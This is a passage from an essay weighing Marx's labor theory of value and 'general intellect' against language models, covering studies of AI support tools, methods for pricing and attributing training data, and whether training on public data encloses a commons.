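George Caffentzis, an American philosopher, defends a more traditional position in "Why Machines Cannot Create Value", an essay in his collection *In letters of blood and fire* (2013). One objection is that a plant with almost no workers can be extremely profitable. In his chapter for Bellofiore and colleagues, Caffentzis responds with an argument from the third volume of *Capital*, that competition divides surplus value among owners in proportion to what each has invested.

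Suppose two industries each invest 100. Chemicals spends 80 on plant and materials and 20 on wages, while restaurants spend 20 on equipment and food and 80 on wages. If every 1 paid in wages yields 1 of surplus value, chemical workers produce a surplus of 20 and restaurant workers 80. Investors will move money out of chemicals and into restaurants, which raises chemical prices and lowers restaurant prices, until both industries make a profit of 50. The chemical owners then receive 30 more than the surplus their workers produced. On this view, the profits of an automated plant come largely from workers in other places, and if every industry automated completely there would be no surplus left to share.

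Caffentzis concludes that automation in some industries has to go along with new labor-intensive ones. He had expected something very different in 1975, when he helped edit the first issue of *Zerowork*, a journal that drew on the Fragment at a time when many people thought machines would soon do most jobs. But by his account, the American workweek had stayed at about forty hours since 1950, real wages stopped growing in the 1970s, and employment moved into services such as cooking and nursing. Feminists in the wages for housework campaign, including Silvia Federici and Selma James, had pointed out how much work goes into raising and looking after people. Most of it was unpaid, and Marx had barely counted it. Caffentzis didn't expect machines to take it over soon.

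This history is good evidence against the forecasts of the 1960s, but weaker evidence for his theory. An economist who doesn't use labor values would explain the shift into services by saying that cheap factory goods left people with more money for restaurants and health care. The shift also doesn't show what would happen if machines could do most service jobs too.

Critics since Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk in the 1890s have also objected that, once owners share out surplus in this way, prices no longer match the labor in each product. Chemicals, for example, sell for more than their labor value and restaurant meals for less. Later economists, working from the ideas of Piero Sraffa, showed how to calculate prices and profits directly from physical inputs and wages, which makes labor values look unnecessary. Caffentzis thinks they are essential because an individual owner sees only the average profit,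 not where it came from. But this argument assumes that profit comes from labor, which is the point in dispute. If value means labor time, machines can't create it by definition, but that doesn't determine how useful an automated plant is or how much money its owner will make.

### Claims that don't need the labor theory

Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends Marx's view that human labor alone is the ultimate cause of profit. In a letter in reply, Cosmonaut's *Comment on “Why Machines Don’t Create Value”* (2021), a writer sympathetic to Marx objects that Wright's simple model could equally describe landlords living off peasants. Exploitation is older than capitalism, and the model leaves out the pressure to bring in new machines. For readers who don't share that sympathy, the objection suggests testing how much of the theory still works if no hidden quantity of labor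 lies behind prices.

The example of the first firm works without the labor theory of value. If "5 in labor value" is replaced with an ordinary cost that includes a normal profit, the firm still earns extra until its rivals catch up. Joseph Schumpeter, who was not a Marxist, explained the profits of innovators in much the same way. Marx's account of how skill moves into machines and his point that firms use science without paying for it also work, because neither depends on what determines prices.

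The claim about rent also survives, because it requires only an ordinary definition of rent and facts about who produced the knowledge and who controls access to it. Vercellone connects the claim to a crisis in the measurement of labor, but a patent holder can charge for access whether or not labor time ever measured value.

Other claims don't survive without labor values. There is no longer any reason to think that an automated plant's profit comes from the labor of workers in other industries. Virno's claim that the law of value has crumbled also loses its interest, since there was never such a law. Marxists would probably find it hardest to give up the account of exploitation in which everything the owner keeps is unpaid labor. Someone who gives it up can still object to how the gains are divided, but has to argue from who supplied the knowledge and who had the power to charge for it.

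## Does a trained model fit Marx's description?

Marx was writing about looms, railways and telegraphs, so it takes some argument to apply the Fragment to a language model. Four of its claims are specific enough to check: capital absorbs knowledge that society produced, this knowledge then looks like a property of capital, direct labor becomes a minor part of production, and labor time stops being the measure of wealth. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first claim fairly well, the second and third in part, and the fourth hardly at all.

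### The general intellect as software

Kuhar (2025), in *Veliki jezikovni modeli in obči intelekt* ("Large language models and the general intellect"), argues that language models automate the general intellect, not any one person's ability to think. For Kant, a solitary scholar could produce knowledge that was valid for everybody, whereas Marx's general intellect is general because it comes from cooperation that has no single author. That fits how training works, since the patterns a model keeps when it compresses its training texts are mostly those that many texts share.

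Kuhar relies on Matteo Pasquinelli's book *The Eye of the Master* (2023), which extends to AI his view of machines from *On the origins of Marx’s general intellect*. Like Babbage, Pasquinelli thinks a new machine copies a division of labor that already exists. The steam engine, often credited with starting the Industrial Revolution, had existed since the late seventeenth century, but nobody needed so much power until workshops had split jobs into simple operations and built machines to perform them. In the nineteenth century a "computer" was a person, usually a woman, who worked out tables for navigation or astronomy, often at home. Babbage likewise designed his engines to do work that people had already broken into steps. Kuhar says neural networks do the same for the labor of perception, meaning the recognition of patterns.

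In *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*, an article in the Chinese journal *Marxism Studies*, Chen calls AI the "contemporary objectified form of general intellect." Virno had corrected Marx by placing the capacity for language and learning in living people. Chen replies that machines now reproduce that capacity, which is a serious problem for Virno's correction.

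Writers who don't start from Marx have reached similar conclusions. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) contrasts its view of models with the usual debate over whether they are intelligent agents. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) describes language as a compressed record produced by many minds over time, and argues that this helps explain why a system that learns from it gains such general abilities.

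Pasquinelli's account fits some kinds of training better than others. A firm that has divided a job into steps, recorded every step and scored the results has mostly designed the machine. But nobody organized the web that way, and pretraining uses whatever helps to predict the next word, whether it came from a workplace or a fan site.

### Knowledge that isn't in the text

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A good cyclist usually can't explain how she keeps her balance. Economists call this knowledge *tacit*. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes how people acquire it by working alongside someone more experienced. A bank can write down how to fill in a financial model, but a junior banker learns the rest of the job by working on deals.

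The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point against central planning in 1945. Much of the knowledge that an economy runs on belongs to people who know their own circumstances, and it "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, takes this to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle such knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think powerful AI could. In their model, AI turns know-how that was inseparable from its holder into something a firm can record and use elsewhere. Headquarters then has less reason to leave decisions to local managers, so they predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less local autonomy, and find the early evidence largely consistent with that. Know-how could also flow the other way, if a model gives the owner of one café the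 marketing skill that only a chain used to have.

Polanyi's point is about what people can tell, but a model learns from examples and doesn't need anyone to tell it the rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge can't be written down as rules at any length, and that models are valuable for abilities of this kind. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can find the pattern in experts' behavior and express it as steps that novices can follow. These papers are in some tension. If a skill can't be put into rules, the steps must leave part of it out, though apparently not the part a novice most needs. In either case, a model can learn much that experts can't explain, but only if somebody recorded their work.

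### The support agents who taught the system

The clearest measured case comes from chat-based customer support, which leaves a complete record. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. An AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

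The tool's developer had trained it on past chats, labeled with results such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. The tool could so learn when to ask another question, or how to calm an angry customer, without anyone having to explain it.

The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Because the company could train only a few agents at a time, people on the same team got access in different months, and the researchers could compare those who had the tool with those who didn't yet. Agents with access solved 15% more problems an hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their chats slipped a little. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months'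 experience and no tool.

This pattern is expected if the tool was passing on the best agents' methods, since those agents would gain little from their own advice. Weaker agents' messages also came to resemble those of stronger agents, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics customers raise can change too. Top agents had kept spreadsheets of phrases that worked well, according to Employee Benefit News' *Generative AI boosts worker productivity 14%, study finds* (the 14% figure comes from an earlier version of the study), so the tool had in effect turned workers' private notes into a feature of the company's software.

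The company gained most clearly. The researchers roughly estimate that it could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. Customers got shorter chats. Newer agents learned faster and were less likely to quit, and customers treated agents more politely.

The researchers had no pay records, so it is unknown whether any of the agents earned more. Agents received an hourly wage plus bonuses, which managers estimated at 20% to 40% of take-home pay. The managers thought bonuses might have risen, but said that firms commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. Higher targets would reduce the top agents' pay the most, because their output had barely changed. The study reports no payment to these agents for the chats that trained the tool, and suggests that firms may need to reward workers for contributing to training.

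Marx wrote that the worker's way of working passes to capital in the form of a machine, and that his skill loses value as a result. The first claim describes the support center very well. The second is plausible, since experience matters less when a newcomer can match it in two months, but confirming it would require wage data that we don't have.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a stronger design. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where two of the authors work, gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster and got slightly better ratings. Customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before, so the assistant made the service quicker and more pleasant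 without solving more problems. Agents with low ratings gained most, while those in the top fifth got worse ratings and had more customers return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the way these top agents handled several chats at once.

Weaker workers don't always gain most from AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found in an education experiment that the gains depended on how well people could work with the AI. According to the paper, this skill determines who captures the value. A little training narrowed the gap without lowering average performance. Perhaps the difference is that a support tool offers suggestions unasked, whereas a general chatbot is most useful to people who know what to ask.

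### Results that were in nobody's text

Models now get important abilities from paid experts, text from other models and reinforcement learning, as well as from other people's writing. Marx's remark that capital gets general knowledge "free of charge" fits web pages well, but a contractor who writes worked solutions in chemistry is paid, though the developer can use the solutions many times.

Reinforcement learning fits the idea of absorbed knowledge least well, because the model learns from its own attempts. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) describes models as recombining experience that people left behind in text, with no practice of their own. For example, it says that AI "has never personally written code". That was a fair description of early models, but it is harder to apply to a model that has written thousands of programs during training and learned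 from the ones that passed their tests.

Kuhar writes that models only rearrange existing information, but this is no longer true. In July 2026, mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Fable model. The conjecture, from 1939, is roughly that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The model learned the mathematics and the question from other people's work, but nobody had written down the answer. So "absorbed from society" accurately describes where a model starts, but not everything it can end up containing.

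Polanyi held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) infers that a result no human grasps intuitively is explicit knowledge without a root. Anyone with the training can check the counterexample in a short calculation, but seeing why it exists takes more work. The paper quotes Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, saying that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". In Marx's factory, the worker didn't understand the science that ran the machine but an engineer somewhere did, whereas at first nobody understands why some of these new results are true.

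### Whose knowledge it appears to be

Kuhar argues that when someone uses a chatbot, they lose sight of both the workers who build the system and moderate its output and the writers whose articles and posts it learned from. The chatbot's answer seems to come from the company's product alone. Chen, like Marx, objects to who owns the machine, and expects AI under socialism to give people more free time. But his main example of recent progress, DeepSeek, is also a private company's model.

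A mill owner keeps a loom from his rivals by having it in his mill, but a model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so its owner has to keep it secret or rely on the law. Kuhar points out that when DeepSeek released a model for free, programmers around the world began building on it, which threatened American companies that sold subscriptions. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, so a free copy doesn't make its users independent. But the idea that capital holds the knowledge fits models with public weights much less well than the closed models of the frontier developers.

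People also keep their knowledge when a model is trained on it. A forum answer is still on the forum, and the top support agents could still do everything they did before. But people may lose skill later by relying on the tool. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a study in which experienced endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths without AI after they had begun using it routinely. In another study, software developers who learned a new code library with AI understood it less well than those who learned it without.

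The support agents seem to have learned from their tool, whereas Marx expected machinery to take skill away from workers. When outages stopped the tool's suggestions, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The gains were largest among those who had followed its advice closely, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

### How much labor remains

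In one sense direct labor has already become marginal. When a model drafts a contract, nobody is writing at that moment, and the cost is mostly chips, electricity and work done earlier. In the workplaces researchers have studied, though, people still did much of the job. Alibaba's agents used an AI suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and a person answered every customer the company's older chatbot couldn't help. But those tools date from 2020 to 2024, and newer models can do much more without help, so the studies probably understate how far labor could shrink. An agent who approves suggested replies fits Marx's description of a "watchman and regulator" well.

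Li (2026), in *From Classic Labor to the Labor of the 'General Intellect'*, expects research, art and education to become the main forms of labor in an economy based on general intellect. This is hard to reconcile with models that now do research themselves. This evidence does not establish what will happen to wages and employment across the economy.

Marx's claim about labor time fits the evidence least well. Managers in both support studies measured time closely, and one company paid its agents by the hour. The hours spent on a mathematical proof are a poor guide to its usefulness, but that was just as true before AI, so Heinrich's objection applies here too. Marx also expected production for sale to break down, but AI companies sell access by the month or by the token.

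Marx's question about who gets the time that machines save is still a good one. If the tool let the support company do the same work in 12% fewer hours, the company could choose either to cut a 40-hour week to about 35 at the same weekly pay or to keep the week as it was and employ fewer people.

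## How much of a model's value comes from its training data?

To pay the support agents fairly for the chats that trained the AI tool, we would need to know how much of the tool's value came from those chats and how much from the software, the chips and the underlying OpenAI model. The same problem arises for everyone whose writing helped train a frontier model. Estimates of the data's share range from almost nothing to almost everything, mainly because people measure different things.

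### The cost of writing it all again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. This is the data's *replacement cost*, the cost of producing an equally useful dataset from scratch. Most developers disclose only how much data they used, so the estimate counts words and ignores quality. It assumes a writer produces 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

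At those rates, a thousand words cost about $2.14, a novel about $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* $85,560. The publisher invested $32 million in the fifteenth edition before printing, so the method is very conservative. Kandpal and Raffel compared the results with existing estimates of what the chips, the electricity and (for some models) the engineers had cost. For every model, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

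The method gives a similar result for Olmo 3. Its 5.9 trillion tokens come to perhaps 4.4 trillion words, which would cost about $9.5 billion to type, against a computing bill of $2.75 million. (This overstates the cost a little, because the team used some pages more than once.)

The cost of producing training data is a poor measure of how much value it adds to a model. So Kandpal and Raffel's result doesn't imply, as Williams concludes, that training materials account for most of a model's value and that the work done inside the AI companies is incidental in comparison. If ten thousand people spent a year copying out old phone directories, the copies would be very expensive to produce and would hardly improve a model. A price based on word count is also the same for a page of spam as for a page of a textbook.

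Training a model also requires both data and computing, so the model's whole value could be credited to either one. Knowing that one would cost 300 times as much as the other doesn't settle how to divide it.

Replacement cost sets a ceiling on the price of text, since no buyer would pay more than it costs to have the text written again. But buyers pay that much only if they have no cheaper option, and they can copy web text. The replacement-cost estimate is best read as a measure of how much work developers got without paying for it.

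### Taking one contributor away

Another approach is to ask how much less the model would be worth without a particular person's data. Economists call this difference the person's *marginal contribution*.

Suppose three people supply data. A and B know the same thing, and a model trained on data from either of them, or from both, is worth 60. C knows something different, which adds 40, so a model trained on all three is worth 100. If A leaves, the model can still learn everything A knew from B's data, so it is still worth 100. A's marginal contribution is therefore 0, as is B's, while C's is 40. Paying each person their marginal contribution would cost 40 in total, even though the model's value would fall by 60 if A and B both left.

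The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem. It is the average amount a contributor adds on joining the group, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
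| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

For *n* contributors, the formula is:

share of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *V*(*S* and *i*) − *V*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is the number of people in the group, and *V* is the value of a model trained on the group's data. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group arrives before *i*. For A, the formula gives ⅓ × 60 for arriving first, ⅙ × 60 for arriving after C alone, and nothing for arriving after B, which adds up to 30.

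*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the properties that make this rule attractive. The shares add up to the whole value, equivalent contributors get equal shares, people who add nothing get nothing, and if the data serve several tasks, a person's total is the sum of their shares for each task. But A could cheat by registering the same data under two names. There would then be three equivalent contributors with 20 each, and A would collect 40.

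If a thousand people knew what A and B know, each would get 0.06. The group would still get 60, but a person who wrote a few forum answers would hardly notice the payment.

The table also divides the entire 100 among the people who supplied data and gives the developer nothing. If the developer counts as a fourth contributor, and the data are worth nothing until the developer uses them, the Shapley shares are 60 for the developer, 20 for C, and 10 each for A and B. With a thousand people in A's position, the developer would get more than 59.9 of the 60 that their knowledge adds, because the developer is essential and each of them is replaceable. If several developers could build the same model, they would be replaceable too, and the data suppliers' share would rise. The share of a model's value that the Shapley method assigns to data therefore depends on who counts as a contributor and how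 many rivals each one has.

A market pushes the price of common knowledge even lower. Because the developer needs data from A or B but not both, if A asks for 20, B can offer 15, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the trouble of handing over a file. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that competition drives the price of information toward the cost of copying it, which is close to zero. They want the people who produce information to bargain together. A and B could then threaten to withhold data worth 60, whereas neither has any leverage alone. But if a thousand people know the same thing, a single person selling separately is enough to undo the bargain.

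### What buyers pay

Real deals mostly follow this pattern, and the money goes to sellers whose material is hard to replace. Anthropic relied for years on *fair use*, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. It first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Later that month, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year deal. Some publishers have had to sue first. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

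Companies seldom announce prices. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* at least $20 million a year. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for three years of use in training, which is a good deal more than the $150 it would cost to type a novel. (Anthropic's settlement with book authors was over pirated copies, so it is a poor guide to what a license is worth.)

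Training is also becoming a smaller part of these agreements, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), which draws on deals logged by Rob Kelly. Publishers increasingly sell access to articles that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. Yahoo was the first company to sign up to a collective license that pays according to how an answer uses an article and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, 2026).

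This is probably because few outlets have this morning's news and no finished model contains it, while much of an old archive can be found elsewhere. Even so, Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that the buyers set the terms. Data brokers' business of reselling scraped content is worth an estimated $1 billion or so a year, and very little of that money reaches the newsrooms.

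Developers pay much more readily for knowledge that nobody has written down. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her work to ChatGPT. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, about twelve times the wage in Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, and ended up at Mercor, a company that supplies training data. She wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer good. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. AI companies have paid billions of dollars in total for professional standards like these.

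Some data are sold by the item. *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("AI data companies on the rampage"), published in 2026 by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, quotes prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of the steps one user took, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Buyers there have begun to check their purchases by *ablation*, which measures a batch's marginal contribution directly by training with and without it and comparing the results. This works because the buyer is testing one large purchase. Some suppliers have lost customers when their data turned out to be messy.

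All this is still small next to spending on computing. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its experts, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), which relays a report by The Information. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. Mercor's revenue from all its AI model customers was about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure.

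The comparison is imperfect because Mercor has several large competitors, so total spending on expert data is higher, and because Anthropic's computing bill covers answering customers' questions as well as training. Frontier developers don't usually publish the cost of a single training run, but their computing bills are growing fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

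Investors also value the firms that organize expert labor far above what the experts earn. Mercor's chief executive announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

### Other people's data

Someone who dislikes these prices could refuse to sell, but that doesn't help much if other people's data reveal the same thing. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a platform that buys personal data from two users. The platform wants to predict what each user is like, and full information about either one is worth 1 to it. The first user would normally want 0.5 for giving up her privacy. Because the two users are very alike, her data also reveal most of what there is to know about the second user, who then has little privacy left to protect and sells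 cheaply. The second user's data reveal the first user's information too, so she also has to accept a low price, and the platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing.

Each user's price depends on how much extra information she gives away once the other has sold. If the data are exact and the correlation between the users is ρ, that extra share is 1 − ρ², or about 0.1 when ρ is 0.95. The first user would then accept about 0.05 instead of 0.5, and a second user who values her privacy at 1 would accept about 0.1. The platform pays about 0.15 for both users' data, less than the 0.5 it would have paid for the first user's alone.

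A low price therefore doesn't show that people care little about their data. If the second user valued her privacy at 10, the platform would do best to buy only from the first user, for 0.5, and the second would lose nine tenths of her privacy without being paid. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, and that under some conditions people would be better off if the market were shut down.

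Their model is about privacy, but most people who write online want others to read their work. An author may instead want to protect the market for a skill, and the same mechanism seems to apply there. An illustrator who keeps all her drawings off the web gains little if the model has learned a similar style from hundreds of other illustrators. Even one of the best support agents, whose chats counted most, could have withheld them with little effect as long as the other top agents used similar methods.

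### Tracing an answer to its sources

Paying people according to how much their data add to a model requires measuring that contribution. *Data attribution* is the attempt to trace a model's output back to the training documents responsible. The exact way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. At $2.75 million per training run, doing this for each of the 9.7 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pool would cost about $27 quadrillion.

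Exact Shapley values are even harder to compute, because they require a value for every possible group of contributors, and thirty contributors form more than a billion groups. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes a shortcut that samples 64 random orders and trains a small model in place of the real one. That could work for a few dozen datasets, but it can't rank billions of web pages. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) mentions a newer method, In-Run Data Shapley, which approximates the values during a single training run.

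Most research uses a different estimate, called *influence functions*. Every training document pushes the model's weights in some direction. The method counts a document as influential if its push would make a given output more likely, after correcting for how sharply the model's errors change as the weights move in different directions. The result is approximate, but it takes far less computing than retraining.

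In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To test facts, they trained a second model without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept the facts that only the first model had learned and checked whether influence functions could find the omitted sentences. At best, 35% of the ten sentences ranked most influential were the right ones, and in a model trained on Wikipedia at most 26% were. About two thirds of the top-ranked sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the fact, for instance Paris without France. The method did much better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% for one construction.

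Their filtering experiment also shows that marginal contributions can be small. Removing those sentences from Wikipedia only lowered the model's score from 20.5% to 17.3% on the facts it had a fair chance to learn. The model could apparently infer or guess many of the answers from the rest of the text.

Attribution gets harder when many documents say the same thing, as with A and B. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by teaching a model invented facts, so that the documents behind each fact were known. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents found by TRAK, a widely used method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Another method's share fell only from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of the problem was that the methods averaged over whole documents, though only a few words in each mattered. Scoring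 just the most relevant words, with a different measure of error, raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. Attribution can therefore be improved, though these tests covered only fine-tuning of a model with 4 billion weights.

Other findings also make it risky to base payments on these scores now. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of removing data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, found that payments based on attribution can fall even while a model keeps the value of the authors' work.

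Researchers can measure how much data contributes fairly well in some cases. A developer can compare models trained with and without a large block of data, as buyers of expert data already do. When a chatbot looks up a few articles to answer a question, there are few enough sources to estimate how much each one contributed, and the search company Parallel pays publishers on that basis, according to *Compensation Design* (2026).

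Nobody can yet reliably measure how much one ordinary web page contributed to a frontier model. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call attribution "still largely unsolved". They also point out that a common fact such as the color of grass needs no attribution, a newspaper's investigation clearly does, and many cases in between are unclear. Better methods would still need access to the training data, and developers' public summaries are far too vague to replace it.

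## Does training on public data enclose a commons?

Nobody can yet work out what one web page added to a model, so some critics look at public writing, code and images as a whole. They call this body of work a *commons*, a resource that many people share, and accuse AI companies of *enclosing* it, or turning it into private property. The term "enclosure" comes from the history of English farmland.

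### Common land

In an English village of about 1600, the local lord usually owned the common land, but many villagers had rights to graze animals there, gather firewood or grow crops. Over more than two centuries, landowners replaced these shared rights with private fields behind hedges and ditches. They did much of this through Parliament, which passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, covering about a fifth of England. Villagers who could prove a legal right usually got a small plot in exchange. Those who had used the common only by custom often got nothing, and many ended up working for wages. Marx tells this story at length near the end of the first volume of *Capital*, because he thought it explained where factory owners found their workers.

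Historians still disagree about the gains from enclosure. Supporters have argued since the eighteenth century that a farmer with one fenced farm had more reason to drain and improve it than a farmer with scattered strips. E. P. Thompson called enclosure "class robbery". The astronomer Williams agrees with Thompson, though he admits that commoners were desperately poor beforehand and that some villages consented in the hope of better harvests. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022) found that enclosure under the parliamentary acts of 1750 to 1830 led to significantly higher crop yields and also to more unequal landholding.

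The best-known argument against commons is the "tragedy of the commons", from a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow is worth 100 to its owner but does 150 of damage by eating grass that the other cows need. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, or 15, and so gains 85 by adding the cow. The other nine herders have the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until the grass is gone.

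The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Hardin had described a pasture without rules, whereas real commons often have them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Ostrom found that commons tend to last when it is clear who may use them, when the users help make the rules, and when somebody checks that the rules are followed and punishes cheating, mildly at first. English commons had such rules too, and Williams concludes that these commons were stolen and did not collapse. Heldring and colleagues are less impressed by the commons, since private fields produced more.

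### Why information is different

A million people can read a Wikipedia article without using it up, whereas each cow added to Hardin's shared pasture leaves less grass for the others. So there is no need to fence off information to prevent overuse. The usual argument for restricting access anyway is that authors and inventors need an income.

In 2003 the legal scholar James Boyle described the growth of intellectual property as a "second enclosure movement". American copyright lasted at most 28 years under the first federal law of 1790, and now usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Williams thinks the comparison with the enclosure of farmland is only partly right, because stronger copyright also helped some writers and artists make a living. Programmers have also used copyright to protect a commons. The GNU General Public License lets anyone copy and change a program, but people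 who distribute a modified version must do so on the same terms, which is in effect a boundary of the kind Ostrom recommended.

Volunteers built much of the data commons (the freely accessible material on which developers train models) without a boss or a market price to direct them. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler calls this *peer production*, and his examples include Wikipedia, the Linux operating system and academic science. Such projects have to guard against people who take the shared wealth for private gain and people whose contributions do more harm than good. They handle the second problem with reviewers, such as Wikipedia's editors, who accept or reject contributions.

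### What would AI enclose?

Williams argues that AI makes a real enclosure of information possible for the first time. Film studios have long made money from Sherlock Holmes, but nobody had a way to turn most of human culture into private capital at once. English landowners had the power to take the commons long before capitalism gave them a strong reason to, whereas companies, he suggests, had a reason to enclose information but lacked the means. He also thinks AI undermines peer production by flooding reviewers with bad contributions, much as enclosure destroyed commoners' way of life as well as taking their pasture.

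The obvious objection is that the texts are still available, and Williams concedes that in a limited view the existing commons are untouched. Unlike a villager who lost his grazing rights and might have had to sell his cow, a Wikipedia reader still has every article and can now ask a model about them too. Wikipedia's contributors also publish under a license that permits commercial reuse if the user gives credit and shares any adaptation on the same terms, though whether those conditions apply to a trained model is unsettled. The AI company owns something new, the model, and if it publishes the weights, the public has more than it started with.

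Williams considers whether AI companies resemble fertilizer makers, who sell farmers something that improves the harvest. He answers that scholars mostly don't work for profit, while the companies are trying to amass fortunes. That complaint is about how the gains are divided, and it could be fair even if nobody had enclosed anything.

To justify the word "enclosure," critics have to show that AI damages the commons indirectly, because using text doesn't deplete it. AI can do such damage by overloading the servers that deliver the text or by using up the time of the people who write and check it.

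### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. People began asking fewer questions there after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To estimate how much of the decline came from ChatGPT, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to those sites. A later version of the study put the drop at 25% within six months. The votes that posts received stayed fairly stable, so the decline probably wasn't limited to bad posts.

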